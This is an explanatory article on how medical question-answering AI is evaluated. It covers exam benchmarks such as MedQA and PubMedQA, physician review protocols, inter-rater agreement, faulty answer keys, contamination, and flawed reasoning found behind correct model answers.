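# Physician Validation of Medical Question-Answering AI: Why Exam Scores Are Not Enough and What Expert Reviews Have Found

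## How medical question-answering AI is tested, and what a physician review consists of

Medical question-answering AI is software that writes answers to medical questions asked in ordinary language. A patient might ask whether a new tablet could have caused a rash. A doctor might ask which antibiotic suits someone with failing kidneys, or what the trials of a treatment have found. Current systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text. Some are general-purpose models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude. Others are clinical AI tools, such as OpenEvidence, which adapt an LLM to medical use and usually look up medical sources before answering.

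Physicians and the public both now commonly use AI for medical purposes. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026, and over 80% said they use AI in their work, double the share in 2023. That figure covers all professional uses, including paperwork. Nearly 40% use AI to summarize research and standards of care, which is closer to question answering, according to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). About a third of US adults turn to AI tools for health information or advice, according to a March 2026 poll by the health-policy organization KFF, cited in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026).

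Physician validation means having qualified doctors judge an AI system's answers using a stated procedure, before or during the system's use. In the AMA survey, 88% of doctors said that validation of safety and efficacy was important to their adopting AI. The older and cheaper way of testing these systems doesn't require a doctor to read the answers.

### Exam questions and research abstracts

The older way to test medical question-answering AI is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring. Its answer key contains the answers counted as correct.

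The best-known medical benchmark is MedQA. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The US part holds 12,723 questions, drawn from real exams and from mock tests that anyone could find online, and 1,273 of them form the test set. Some ask for a single fact. Others describe a patient and ask for the likeliest diagnosis, the best treatment or the next examination. Each offers four options, one of them right. An invented item of this kind:

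> A 72-year-old man with stable angina has felt tired and cold for five months and has gained 5 kg. His pulse is 52 per minute and his skin is dry. His thyroid-stimulating hormone is high and his free thyroxine is low. Which of the following is the most appropriate treatment? (A) Methimazole (B) Levothyroxine (C) Radioactive iodine (D) Prednisone

The answer key lists B as the correct answer. A model earns one point for choosing B and none for any other choice, and its score is its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right. Guessing would yield about 25%. The best method of 2020 reached 36.7% on the US questions. Leading models now score close to 100%, but *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, still includes those questions.

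PubMedQA tests the reading of research instead. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, took papers whose titles are questions from PubMed, the search engine for biomedical articles. The model receives the title and the abstract with its conclusion cut off, and has to answer yes, no or maybe. Another invented item:

> Do nurse telephone calls after discharge reduce readmission in heart failure? We randomly assigned 412 patients to telephone calls or usual care. Within 30 days, 37 of 206 patients in the call group and 39 of 206 in the usual-care group returned to hospital (p = 0.80).

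The correct answer in the key is "no", based on this one paper's results. A model therefore earns the point by reading the abstract correctly, even if larger trials have since found the opposite. Two M.D. candidates labeled 1,000 such items, one with the paper's conclusion in view and one without it. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any item they could not agree on. Half of the 1,000 items became the test set. On that set, the candidate who worked without the conclusions matched the final label only 78.0% of the time, so the task is not trivial for a trained reader.

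Researchers report PubMedQA results as accuracy and macro-F1. Macro-F1 scores each class of answer separately and averages the scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A class's score falls both when a system misses members of the class and when it puts wrong items into it. For example, a system that answers "yes" to everything has an accuracy of 55.2%, because 55.2% of the items are "yes". Its macro-F1 is only 23.7%, the average of about 71% on the "yes" class and zero on "no" and "maybe". Macro-F1 is also useful for comparing two sets of yes/no verdicts on AI answers, where one verdict is often much rarer than the other.

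### What a match with the key leaves open

Suppose two models both earn the point by choosing levothyroxine for the man with angina, then explain how to treat him. One advises a low starting dose and a repeat blood test some weeks later. The other recommends the full dose from the first day, which can bring on angina or an abnormal heart rhythm in a patient with heart disease.

A benchmark of this type checks whether the final answer matches a key. In a physician review, doctors judge whether the answer and the model's written reasoning, called its rationale, are sound, complete and safe for a patient. A doctor reading the second model's advice would mark an error of commission, which means recommending something that should not be done. If the model had also left out the repeat blood test, that would be an error of omission, which means leaving out something the patient needed.

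Singhal, Azizi and colleagues made the same argument early, in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), their paper on Google's Med-PaLM model. They called multiple-choice accuracy a robust measure that leaves out important details. They used interviews and focus groups with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to help decide what else to rate, and settled on agreement with scientific consensus, the possibility and likelihood of harm, missing content and bias.

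An answer key is still useful because scoring against it costs almost nothing, and two laboratories that score the same output will get the same number. A physician review costs more, and physicians may score the same answer differently, so much of the review's design is an attempt to make their scores more consistent.

### What the questions are about

A benchmark can also be misleading because of the questions it includes. Rajkomar and colleagues, all Apple employees, sorted 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks by patient, topic and purpose, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for most of the sorting. The benchmarks, which do not include MedQA or PubMedQA, contain search-engine queries, posts to a forum where physicians reply, simulated chatbot conversations and cases built on fitness-tracker data. Two physicians checked a sample of 80 questions and found the labels reasonable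 in 97% of cases.

The team then set the purposes of the questions beside the reasons for which Americans visit a doctor's office:

| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| New or acute symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention and screening | 2.7% | 23% |

Questions about children made up 6.4% of the total, and questions about people over 65 made up 4.6%. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2% of questions, and text copied from a medical record appeared in 0.6%. Only 73 questions involved suicidal thoughts. Of these, 62 were forum posts and 9 came from the newest group of benchmarks, which includes chatbot conversations.

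Some of these gaps are less certain than they look. People bring different matters to a chatbot than to a doctor's office, so office visits are only a rough basis for comparison. The age figures depend on clues in the question, so a 70-year-old who does not mention their age counts as a standard adult. The shortage of medical-record text and of conversations about suicide does not depend on either comparison, and it is the more worrying finding. Rajkomar and colleagues argue that these benchmarks provide almost no evidence of whether models do worse on the missing subjects.

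### The choices in a review protocol

A physician review that reuses benchmark questions also inherits the benchmark's gaps, so researchers decide early in the review protocol (the written plan for who will judge what, and how) where the questions will come from. They can reuse benchmark items, write new cases, or collect questions that doctors and patients have really asked. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study at NYU Langone, a New York medical center, that switched from benchmark items to real questions. Peer reviewers had objected that general-purpose models had trained on the answers to the benchmark questions, a problem known as contamination. The researchers then built a set of 100 questions from real physician queries. Real questions resemble practice more closely, but they have no answer key, so the result depends entirely on the people judging the answers.

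Raters, the people who grade the AI's answers, may need more than a medical degree. A family doctor can overlook an outdated choice of drug that a neurologist would spot. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, a study on stress injuries of bone, used five experts from orthopedic surgery, sports medicine, physiotherapy and radiology, each with at least 15 years of experience. Patients, however, are better judges than clinicians of whether an answer is easy for a patient to understand, and Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, criticize studies that had clinicians rate this.

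In a blinded review, the raters do not know which system or person wrote an answer. Raters may still recognize a model by its writing habits after its name is removed, so the bone-injury researchers also removed each model's typical opening and closing phrases and its list of references. This improves the blinding, but it also removes references that a careful doctor would want to check. In *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, two raters scored 6,600 answers without model names. The researchers concede that style could have revealed some models, but think the number of answers made it hard to identify them reliably. Scoring that many answers also gave the raters practice, which may have made the models easier to recognize.

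Reviews also differ in how raters judge the answers. Many have raters score each answer on a scale, often from 1 to 5, which shows how good each answer is, but one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this problem because a rater only has to say which is better. For *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators compared pairs of answers to 120 queries, blinded and in random order. They agreed on 110 and preferred the new system's answer in 76 of those. But the better of two answers can still be dangerous, and a preference count doesn't show this. With a rubric, raters award or deduct points for specific content, such as "advises a low starting dose", but only for content its writers thought of. With harm grades, raters directly judge how badly an answer could hurt a patient, and sometimes how likely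 that is.

The number of raters who see each answer matters more than the size of the panel. NYU Langone had 12 physicians, of whom 3 judged any given response. With one rater per answer, researchers can't tell a bad answer from a strict doctor. With two or more, there will be disagreements, and the protocol needs a rule for settling them. The two raters in the bilingual study discussed each difference until they reached consensus. In *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of OpenBioLLM in neurology*, a third assessor joined the discussion. Both methods produce one final score per answer, so readers can't see how much the raters disagreed unless the researchers also report how often they agreed before the discussion, as the neurology researchers did.

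### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how often two or more raters give the same judgment on the same answer. The simplest measure is raw agreement, a percentage, which overstates raters' consistency whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. Two doctors who each approved nine in ten answers at random would still agree 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

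kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two doctors review 100 answers. They both accept 80, both reject 5 and disagree on 15, so their observed agreement is 0.85. Of those 15, the first doctor alone accepts 8 and the second alone accepts 7, which brings their totals to 88 and 87 accepted answers. By chance, they would both accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the answers and both reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, giving an expected agreement of about 0.781. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

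Two doctors can therefore agree on 85% of the answers and still have a rather poor kappa. At least one doctor rejected 20 of the answers, but both rejected only 5 of them. They agree about the many good answers but mostly disagree about which ones are bad, and the main purpose of a safety review is to find the bad ones. If the doctors had accepted and rejected answers in roughly equal numbers, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.70.

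Published results show the same effect. The evaluators in the pairwise study above agreed on 92% of queries, with a kappa of 0.81. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, a study of chatbot answers to vascular and surgical patients' questions, raters gave identical scores on the clinical rubrics to 98.2% of 110 answers. Yet the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.49. Nearly all the answers had received the same score, so there was too little variation to estimate kappa precisely, and the confidence interval ran from about 0 to 1. A low kappa with this much uncertainty is weak evidence of anything, including poor raters, and is easier to interpret alongside the raw counts.

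There is also no fixed threshold for kappa. The neurology researchers considered a kappa above 0.7 acceptable, while the bilingual study's researchers called anything above 0.75 excellent.

### The usual size and quality of published reviews

*A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people had rated LLM output. The review covers an earlier generation of models but remains a useful baseline. Most studies rated 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where a mistake can reach a patient quickly, had the fewest raters, with a median of 2 judging a median of 22 outputs. Only 41 studies (29%) reported blinding their raters, and 80 (56%) did not report whether raters were blinded.

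Tam and colleagues proposed a protocol called QUEST in response. For clinical uses, they recommend at least 130 outputs and six raters, who are trained beforehand. If the raters disagree too much, the organizers revise the guidelines, retrain the raters and repeat the rating until they reach consensus, such as a kappa of 0.7. This should remove disagreement caused by vague instructions, but it could also suppress real disagreement, since doctors often differ on what a good answer is.

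The review by Yang and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers 71 studies that had appeared by July 2025. By the counts in their tables, 47 of the 71 used five raters or fewer, and 22 of those had only one or two. In 51 studies, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Raters assessed accuracy in 56 studies and potential harm in just 12. Five studies did not define what they were rating. All but one of the 71 tested versions of ChatGPT built on models that OpenAI has since replaced. The two reviews chose their studies by different rules, so comparing them cannot show whether practice improved, but small panels were still common in the later review.

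Blinding looks no better in the narrower field of diabetes education materials. The August 2026 review *Assessing the information quality of AI-generated patient educational materials for diabetes* covers 24 studies. Six clearly reported full blinding, four reported partial blinding, and 14 either did not use it or did not mention it. Ten of the 24 gave a statistic for agreement between raters.

The numbers are small because the answers take so long to read. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, from October 2026, puts one model's output on 40 detailed cases at 400 to 500 pages. To compare four models, reviewers with expertise in three vascular specialties would have to read up to 2,000 pages. Many researchers have therefore turned to automated graders, LLMs that mark answers in place of a human rater. Their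 agreement with human raters varies. In the pairwise study, four automated graders picked the same answer as the two evaluators on 76% to 94% of the queries where the evaluators agreed with each other, and those were presumably the easier queries.

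## MedQA: what doctors found behind the exam scores

MedQA scores rose from 67.6% in late 2022 to 100% in September 2026. During that time, some doctors read the longer answers that the same models wrote for patients, and others checked the exam's questions and answer key.

### Two models with the same exam score

Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose Google model without special medical training, scored 67.6% on MedQA. It answered each question 11 times, and its most frequent choice counted as its answer. The best earlier model had reached 50.3%, according to the December 2022 preprint of *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*.

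Google's researchers then adapted Flan-PaLM to answer questions from the public, using 40 of the sample answers clinicians had written as training examples. The training produced a short string of extra numbers that goes in front of every question and works somewhat like a standing instruction. It left the model's 540 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) unchanged. The researchers called the result Med-PaLM. They also adapted Flan-PaLM to multiple-choice questions in the same way, and this version scored 67.2% on MedQA. The exam score and the answers to the public therefore came from two different adaptations of the same model, neither of which had much room to add medical knowledge.

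The physician review used 140 questions like those people type into a search engine, such as whether blood in phlegm is serious. One panel of clinicians answered all of them. A second panel of nine clinicians in the US, the UK and India rated those answers and the two models' answers without knowing the source of each.

The raters assessed each answer using 12 questions. They judged how it related to scientific consensus, how badly it could harm someone who acted on it, and how likely that harm was. For six questions, they looked for signs of correct or incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning, and a single answer could show both kinds. The remaining three covered content that should not be there, missing content, and information that would be wrong for a particular group of patients. Three clinicians had first tested the questions, and the researchers revised the instructions until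 the three gave similar ratings.

| Verdict of the raters | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Could lead to severe harm or death | 11.0% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Leaves out important content | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Contains wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
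| Shows incorrect reasoning | 14.3% | 10.1% | 2.3% |

(The preprint gives slightly different figures for consensus and harm in different places, but the differences are all below one percentage point.)

The exam could not reveal the gap between the two models because the writer of a multiple-choice question has already decided what the issue is and reduced the possible responses to four. A person who asks about blood in phlegm supplies no such list, so the model has to decide which causes to mention and when to send the person to a doctor. Flan-PaLM left out something important in almost half of its answers. It learned from the 40 examples what a good answer contains, and omissions fell by two-thirds while the exam score did not change.

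Clinicians also made errors of omission. One clinician, asked how to stop diarrhoea, recommended fluids and light meals and warned against taking Imodium for an infection. The rater found this incomplete. Med-PaLM's answer also covered replacing lost salts and seeing a doctor if the diarrhoea lasted more than a few days.

Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong content slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's, though that difference is within the margin of error, and about 13 times as often as the clinicians'. The researchers attribute this to Med-PaLM's longer answers, which left out less but had more room for mistakes. If reviewers had checked only for agreement with consensus, Med-PaLM would have scored level with clinicians. Five raters without medical training found 80.3% of Med-PaLM's answers helpful, against 91.1% of the clinicians'.

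The review's main weakness is that only one clinician rated each answer, so the study has no measure of inter-rater agreement. Strict raters probably don't explain a 31-point gap in consensus, but they could easily explain a gap of two or three points. The harm scale came from hospital incident reporting, and the researchers describe the harm ratings as subjective estimates.

Google's next model, Med-PaLM 2, reached 86.5% on MedQA in 2023. This time, in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians compared the model's answers with other physicians' answers, in pairs, on 1,066 questions. They judged the model's answer closer to medical consensus in about 73% of pairs and the physician's in about 12%, and called the rest ties. The model's lead was larger on recall of medical knowledge. These results include no equivalent of the 18.7% in the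 table.

### Eighteen doctors recheck the exam

By 2024, scores were high enough for faults in the exam to matter. Google's Med-Gemini matched the answer key on 91.1% of the test questions, and some of the mismatches might have been errors in the key rather than in the model's answers. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 US primary care physicians to recheck all 1,273 test questions, with at least three physicians per question.

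The physicians first saw the question and its four options without the official answer. They selected every option they considered appropriate, and noted whether the text referred to missing material, such as a figure or a laboratory result, and whether having it would change their answer. They then saw the official answer and could revise their choice. Seeing it earlier could have biased them, since a doctor who knows the expected answer may not notice that an X-ray is missing.

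The researchers counted a question's answer key as wrong if a physician still rejected the answer after seeing it, and counted the question as ambiguous if the physician still selected more than one option.

| Fault | Share of questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 3.8% | 48 |
| Wrong key | 2.9% | 37 |
| More than one acceptable answer | 0.7% | 9 |
| Total | 7.4% | 94 |

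These shares come from simulated committees. For each question, the researchers drew three votes at random from the physicians who had rated it, with repeats allowed. They recorded a fault only if all three votes agreed, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The 2.9% is therefore an average over many draws, not a fixed set of 37 faulty questions. It also depends heavily on the voting rule. When two of the three votes were enough, the researchers discarded up to 20.9% of the questions.

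The true share of wrong answer keys could be lower or higher than 2.9%. The physicians averaged a little over four minutes per question, and nobody instructed them to look anything up. They were also generalists judging questions from many specialties, so some of the keys they rejected may be right. Individual physicians agreed with the committees' verdict on wrong keys 87.6% of the time, but only 74.6% of the time on the questions Med-Gemini had missed, where a reliable verdict would have been most useful.

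On the other hand, seeing the answer key clearly swayed the physicians. The options that any two of them chose overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the key and about 75% afterwards. Some presumably recognized that the key had a better answer than their own, but others may have deferred to it, which could leave errors in the key unnoticed.

Removing the questions with missing information or wrong keys raised Med-Gemini's score by only 0.7 points, to 91.8%, so the model had matched the key on roughly four in five of the questions removed. This is not surprising where a figure is missing, because the text often contains enough to answer the question. Matching a wrong key is more surprising, but Med-Gemini had trained on about 10,000 other MedQA questions and could have learned the habits of the people who write them.

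### What a score of 100% requires

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its new model Darwin had answered every MedQA question correctly. Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that this was the benchmark's first perfect score. A year earlier, the company had announced a score of 100% on the US licensing exam itself, up from 90% two years before, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*.

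A perfect score looks different once some of the keys are wrong. Suppose that a share *f* of the keys is wrong, and that a system always gives the medically right answer. It loses the point on every wrongly keyed question and earns it on all the others:

score = 1 − *f*

If the answer key is wrong on 2.9% of the 1,273 questions, as the physicians found, a system that always gives the medically correct answer would score 97.1%, or about 1,236 questions. To score 100%, a system would also have to give the same wrong answer as the key on each of the other 37, which it would not do by guessing.

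Only questions with wrong answer keys should count toward *f*. When a question is missing information, the official answer may still be right, and a knowledgeable reader may still find it. The argument also doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if the physicians were mistaken about half of the keys they rejected, a medically perfect system would score at most about 98.5%.

The meaning of Darwin's score therefore depends on which questions and answer keys OpenEvidence used, which readers can't tell from the percentage alone. If the company used all 1,273 questions with their original keys, Darwin probably chose several answers that the physicians in Google's study had rejected, and a model that scored 97% could be more medically accurate. If it left out the faulty questions or corrected their keys, a medically perfect system could score 100%, but the result would not be comparable with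 other models' scores on the original full set.

The score also has little to do with the answers most doctors receive. Darwin is a research preview for institutional partners, research collaborators and academic researchers, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. OpenEvidence released three other models free to US clinicians at the same time. It had 1.12 million verified US clinicians as users in September, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

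### Has the model seen the questions before?

A system can match a wrong answer in the key because it has learned how exam writers think, or because the answer follows a guideline that doctors have since abandoned but older texts still repeat. It can also match the key because the questions and answers were in its training data. MedQA is badly exposed to this contamination because the whole set has been public since 2020 and LLMs learn largely from text collected on the web. A model trained on a question and its answer can pick the expected option without working through the case, and it can memorize a mistake in the key as easily as a correct answer.

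Companies rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to check it for test questions, so researchers look for contamination indirectly. Google's team took this approach early on for Flan-PaLM, using results from PaLM, the earlier model it derives from. PaLM's largest version outscored its smallest by a similar amount whether or not the test questions had appeared in the training data, so memorization alone did not explain why larger models scored higher.

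A more direct test compares old exam questions with questions that appeared after a model's training data ends. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, did this with the Japanese medical licensing exam. In August 2025, they gave four models the 2019 and 2025 exams, with web search switched off or, for Grok-4, forbidden in the instructions. The models' training data ended between September 2024 and March 2025, before the health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers on April 28, 2025.

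| Model | 2019 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5 | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.9% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4 | 95.2% | 96.0% |

None of the models did significantly worse on the newer paper. This is good evidence that a model can score above 95% on a licensing exam it has never seen, so contamination isn't needed to explain high scores. It doesn't rule out that a particular model memorized MedQA. New exam papers also resemble old ones, so the 2025 questions were new to the models but covered mostly familiar medicine.

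Researchers can also keep making new questions. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) present MedEvalArena, a benchmark whose questions can change from one round to the next. Six leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, take part in a round robin. Regenerating the questions removes the advantage of having memorized an old set, but someone still has to check that the new answer key is right. That was already difficult for the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set, even though they hardly ever changed.

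### Changing the questions

Another approach is to keep the old question and change the options, which tests whether a model works out its answer or recognizes it. In the invented question about the man with angina and an underactive thyroid, a tester could replace the right answer, levothyroxine, with "none of the other answers" and leave methimazole, radioactive iodine and prednisone in place. A doctor who knows the treatment will see that none of the three fits and choose the new option, but a model that has learned to associate this kind of case with the word "levothyroxine" will no longer find that word among the options.

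In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "none of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new answer was correct in each question, and 68 questions passed. The check matters because many MedQA questions ask for the *best* next step, and when that option is removed, the second best may be defensible.

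All six models did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 percentage points and OpenAI's o3-mini lost 16. The losses were larger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (26 points), Gemini 2.0 Flash (34), GPT-4o (37) and Llama 3.3 70B (38). With 68 questions, each one is worth about 1.5 points, so the order of models with similar losses means little, but the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B is 20 questions.

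Memorization may not explain the whole drop. "None of the other answers" is an unusual option, and a model may rarely choose it because it was seldom correct in the exams in its training data. Medical students might well avoid it for the same reason. Doctors would have to take the altered exam too to show how much of the drop is specific to LLMs. Still, the medicine in the questions had not changed and a clinician had confirmed the answers, so the 38-point drop shows that Llama's original score depended heavily on recognizing the right answer among the options.

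MedQA consists of text, but models show a related weakness on exam questions with images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes stress tests of six leading models on six medical benchmarks that include images. It appears to be the preprint of a study that Nature Medicine published in June 2026. In one test, the researchers removed the images from New England Journal of Medicine questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6%. Some of those questions can be answered from the text alone, so the researchers also used a set of 175 questions that require the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right without it, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

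A model may score well without the image because it memorized the questions, but also because the wording of a case favors one diagnosis or the wrong options are implausible. In any of these cases, the score does not show that the model can read a scan. The models also changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, which is a more serious problem in practice because doctors will phrase the same question differently. The researchers then compared the benchmarks using a rubric developed with guidance from clinicians. They found that the benchmarks measure quite different things, even though developers treat them as interchangeable.

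The models in both studies are now old. The six in the option-replacement test date from early 2025 or before, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The two models whose scores fell least when "none of the other answers" replaced the right option, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were also the ones trained to reason at length before answering. Such training has since become standard, so a current model would probably lose less than GPT-4o did. But the Microsoft researchers found that newer models could be as brittle as older ones, or more so, despite their higher scores, so improvement on the original questions is not enough to show that the weakness has gone. Only a rerun with the same changes would show whether a model on sale today still has it.

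### What exam scores are still good for

Exam scores do measure medical knowledge, and low scores are the most informative. In Google's 2022 tests, the smallest version of PaLM got 25.7% of MedQA questions right, about the same as guessing, while the largest got 58.9%. Even if some questions were contaminated or some answer keys were wrong, the smallest version would still be a poor choice for a clinic, and a hospital can reject such a model without using any of its doctors' time. A high score isn't enough to accept a model, but it does justify going on to tests that require doctors' time.

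A fixed answer key also makes some useful experiments easy to run. Google's researchers had Flan-PaLM answer each MedQA question 41 times and treated disagreement among its answers as a sign of uncertainty. When they withheld the 45% of answers on which the model was least consistent, its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%, so inconsistency gave some warning that an answer might be wrong.

The Japanese results support the view that exams measure something real, because the models tended to do worse on questions that people also found hard. The four models scored between 97.5% and 98.4% on questions that at least 90% of medical students had answered correctly, but between 87.2% and 93.2% on questions that fewer than 70% had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have considerable potential for teaching basic medical knowledge but need substantial refinement and validation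 before they are used in patient care.

The models' mistakes, which a licensed physician and a medical student reviewed together, are part of the reason. Sometimes a model selected more than one option when only one was allowed, which is mostly a failure to follow instructions. Models also confused left and right on X-rays and CT scans. When a clinical case contained a lot of information, they struggled to decide which action should come first, and a doctor would consider that mistake more serious than the score reflects.

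The Japanese exam has a separate rule for dangerous mistakes. About ten of its questions include "taboo" options, and a candidate who selects more than three of these fails, whatever the total score. MedQA has no such rule, so a model loses one point for a wrong answer whether the mistake is harmless or could kill the patient.

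## Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Because exam scores ignore the rationale, doctors can only find faulty reasoning by reading the rationales behind right answers as well as wrong ones.

### GPT-4V and the image questions

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. They used 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a New England Journal of Medicine quiz in which readers look at a photograph or scan and choose among five answers. They ran the questions in October 2023 and March 2024, so the scores are out of date, but few later reviews have examined a model's reasoning as carefully.

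The prompt told GPT-4V to write its response in three parts. It first described the image, then recalled medical knowledge relevant to the question, and finally reasoned step by step to a choice. Nine physicians, one for each specialty group, answered the questions in their own field, first from memory and then with outside resources such as internet searches. They then read GPT-4V's responses beside the journal's official answers and explanations, and marked each part separately:

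| Part of the rationale | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image description | Identifies everything important in the image | Misses minor details, without much effect on the interpretation | Misses or misinterprets key features, or describes things that are not there |
| Recalled knowledge | Accurate and comprehensive | Minor errors or omissions | Wrong or missing knowledge |
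| Step-by-step reasoning | Supports every step | Skips steps or relies on unsupported assumptions | Severely flawed and leads to a wrong conclusion |

GPT-4V chose the right answer to 81.6% of the questions. The physicians scored 77.8% from memory, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They scored 95.2% when they could use outside resources, which is closer to how doctors work.

The model answered 169 questions correctly (81.6%). In 60 of these answers (35.5%), the physicians found a flaw in at least one part of the rationale. The image description was flawed in 46 answers, the reasoning in 21 and the recalled knowledge in 15. Some answers had flaws in more than one part.

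One of the images showed two skin lesions at different angles. GPT-4V correctly chose malignant syphilis, a rare and severe form of the disease, and gave several pieces of evidence for it, but it did not recognize that the two lesions had the same cause. This error would not lower an exam score, but a doctor who relied on the description might look for a second disease and order an unnecessary biopsy.

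GPT-4V could misread an image and still answer correctly, probably because it often didn't need the image, as with GPT-5 in Microsoft's tests. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly without their images, and adding the images did not improve its score.

The 35.5% figure is imprecise, partly because it combines flaws of very different severity. The marking guide defines "incorrect" reasoning as reasoning that leads to a wrong conclusion, so reasoning that ended in the right choice could hardly receive the lowest mark, and most of the 21 reasoning flaws were probably milder. The figure also relies on a single physician's marking of each question. When Jin and colleagues had additional physicians mark the 34 general internal medicine cases, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.70 for the reasoning,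 0.56 for the recalled knowledge and 0.47 for the image description, which was also where flaws were most common.

The physicians also seem to have missed some flaws. Those who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws in GPT-4V's rationales. Each of the nine specialties had only one physician, so this pattern could reflect the subject as much as the rater, but it makes sense that a doctor who doesn't know the answer would overlook a mistake in the argument for it. Nobody assessed the physicians' own reasoning, so it is unknown whether a third of their correct answers would have shown flaws too.

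### Newer models and an expert's ideal answer

Current models read images better than GPT-4V did, and reviewers have moved on to longer written cases. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Ismail, Chen and Merali tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases. Practicing clinicians wrote each case in their own specialty and drafted an ideal answer, which became a rubric of 25 to 62 criteria, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). A second clinician reviewed the rubric, and an expert decided whether each model's answer met each criterion.

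| Type of criterion | Number | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 42.3% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Following instructions | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Style | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In one case, a patient had been admitted with heart failure. Their level of BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain, had since fallen from 1240 to 680, evidence that the body was no longer overloaded with fluid. All three models kept the admission diagnosis and did not use the newer result. In another case, a patient was taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a diuretic and a blood-pressure drug, a combination that can injure the kidneys. Damaged kidneys clear aspirin-like drugs more slowly, so such a drug had built up and was poisoning the patient. No model connected the medication list to the kidney injury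 and then to the poisoning.

Ismail and colleagues kept a case only if the three models averaged below 60% on it, which makes the models look worse, and they don't report how many cases they rejected. The rule also exaggerates the contrast between reasoning and style. Two-thirds of the criteria involve reasoning, so a case usually qualifies because the models reasoned badly on it, while the five style criteria can hardly affect the average. The results are therefore a useful catalogue of mistakes that current models make, but 28.5% to 42.3% is not an estimate of how often they reason correctly in general.

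The worst result was that all the models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria (51%), but 33 of those 55 came from a single obstetric case. Without that case, the share falls to 31%. The patient had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. The expert wanted the models to weigh the benefits of the blood-pressure drug labetalol against the risk of narrowing her airways, but they simply ruled the drug out. Ismail and colleagues defend the criterion by citing a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol intravenously during their hospital stay for the birth, but more than four in five did not. Cautious doctors might agree with the models, but the results can't show how many would, because each criterion has only one final expert verdict.

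### From a laboratory report to a recommendation

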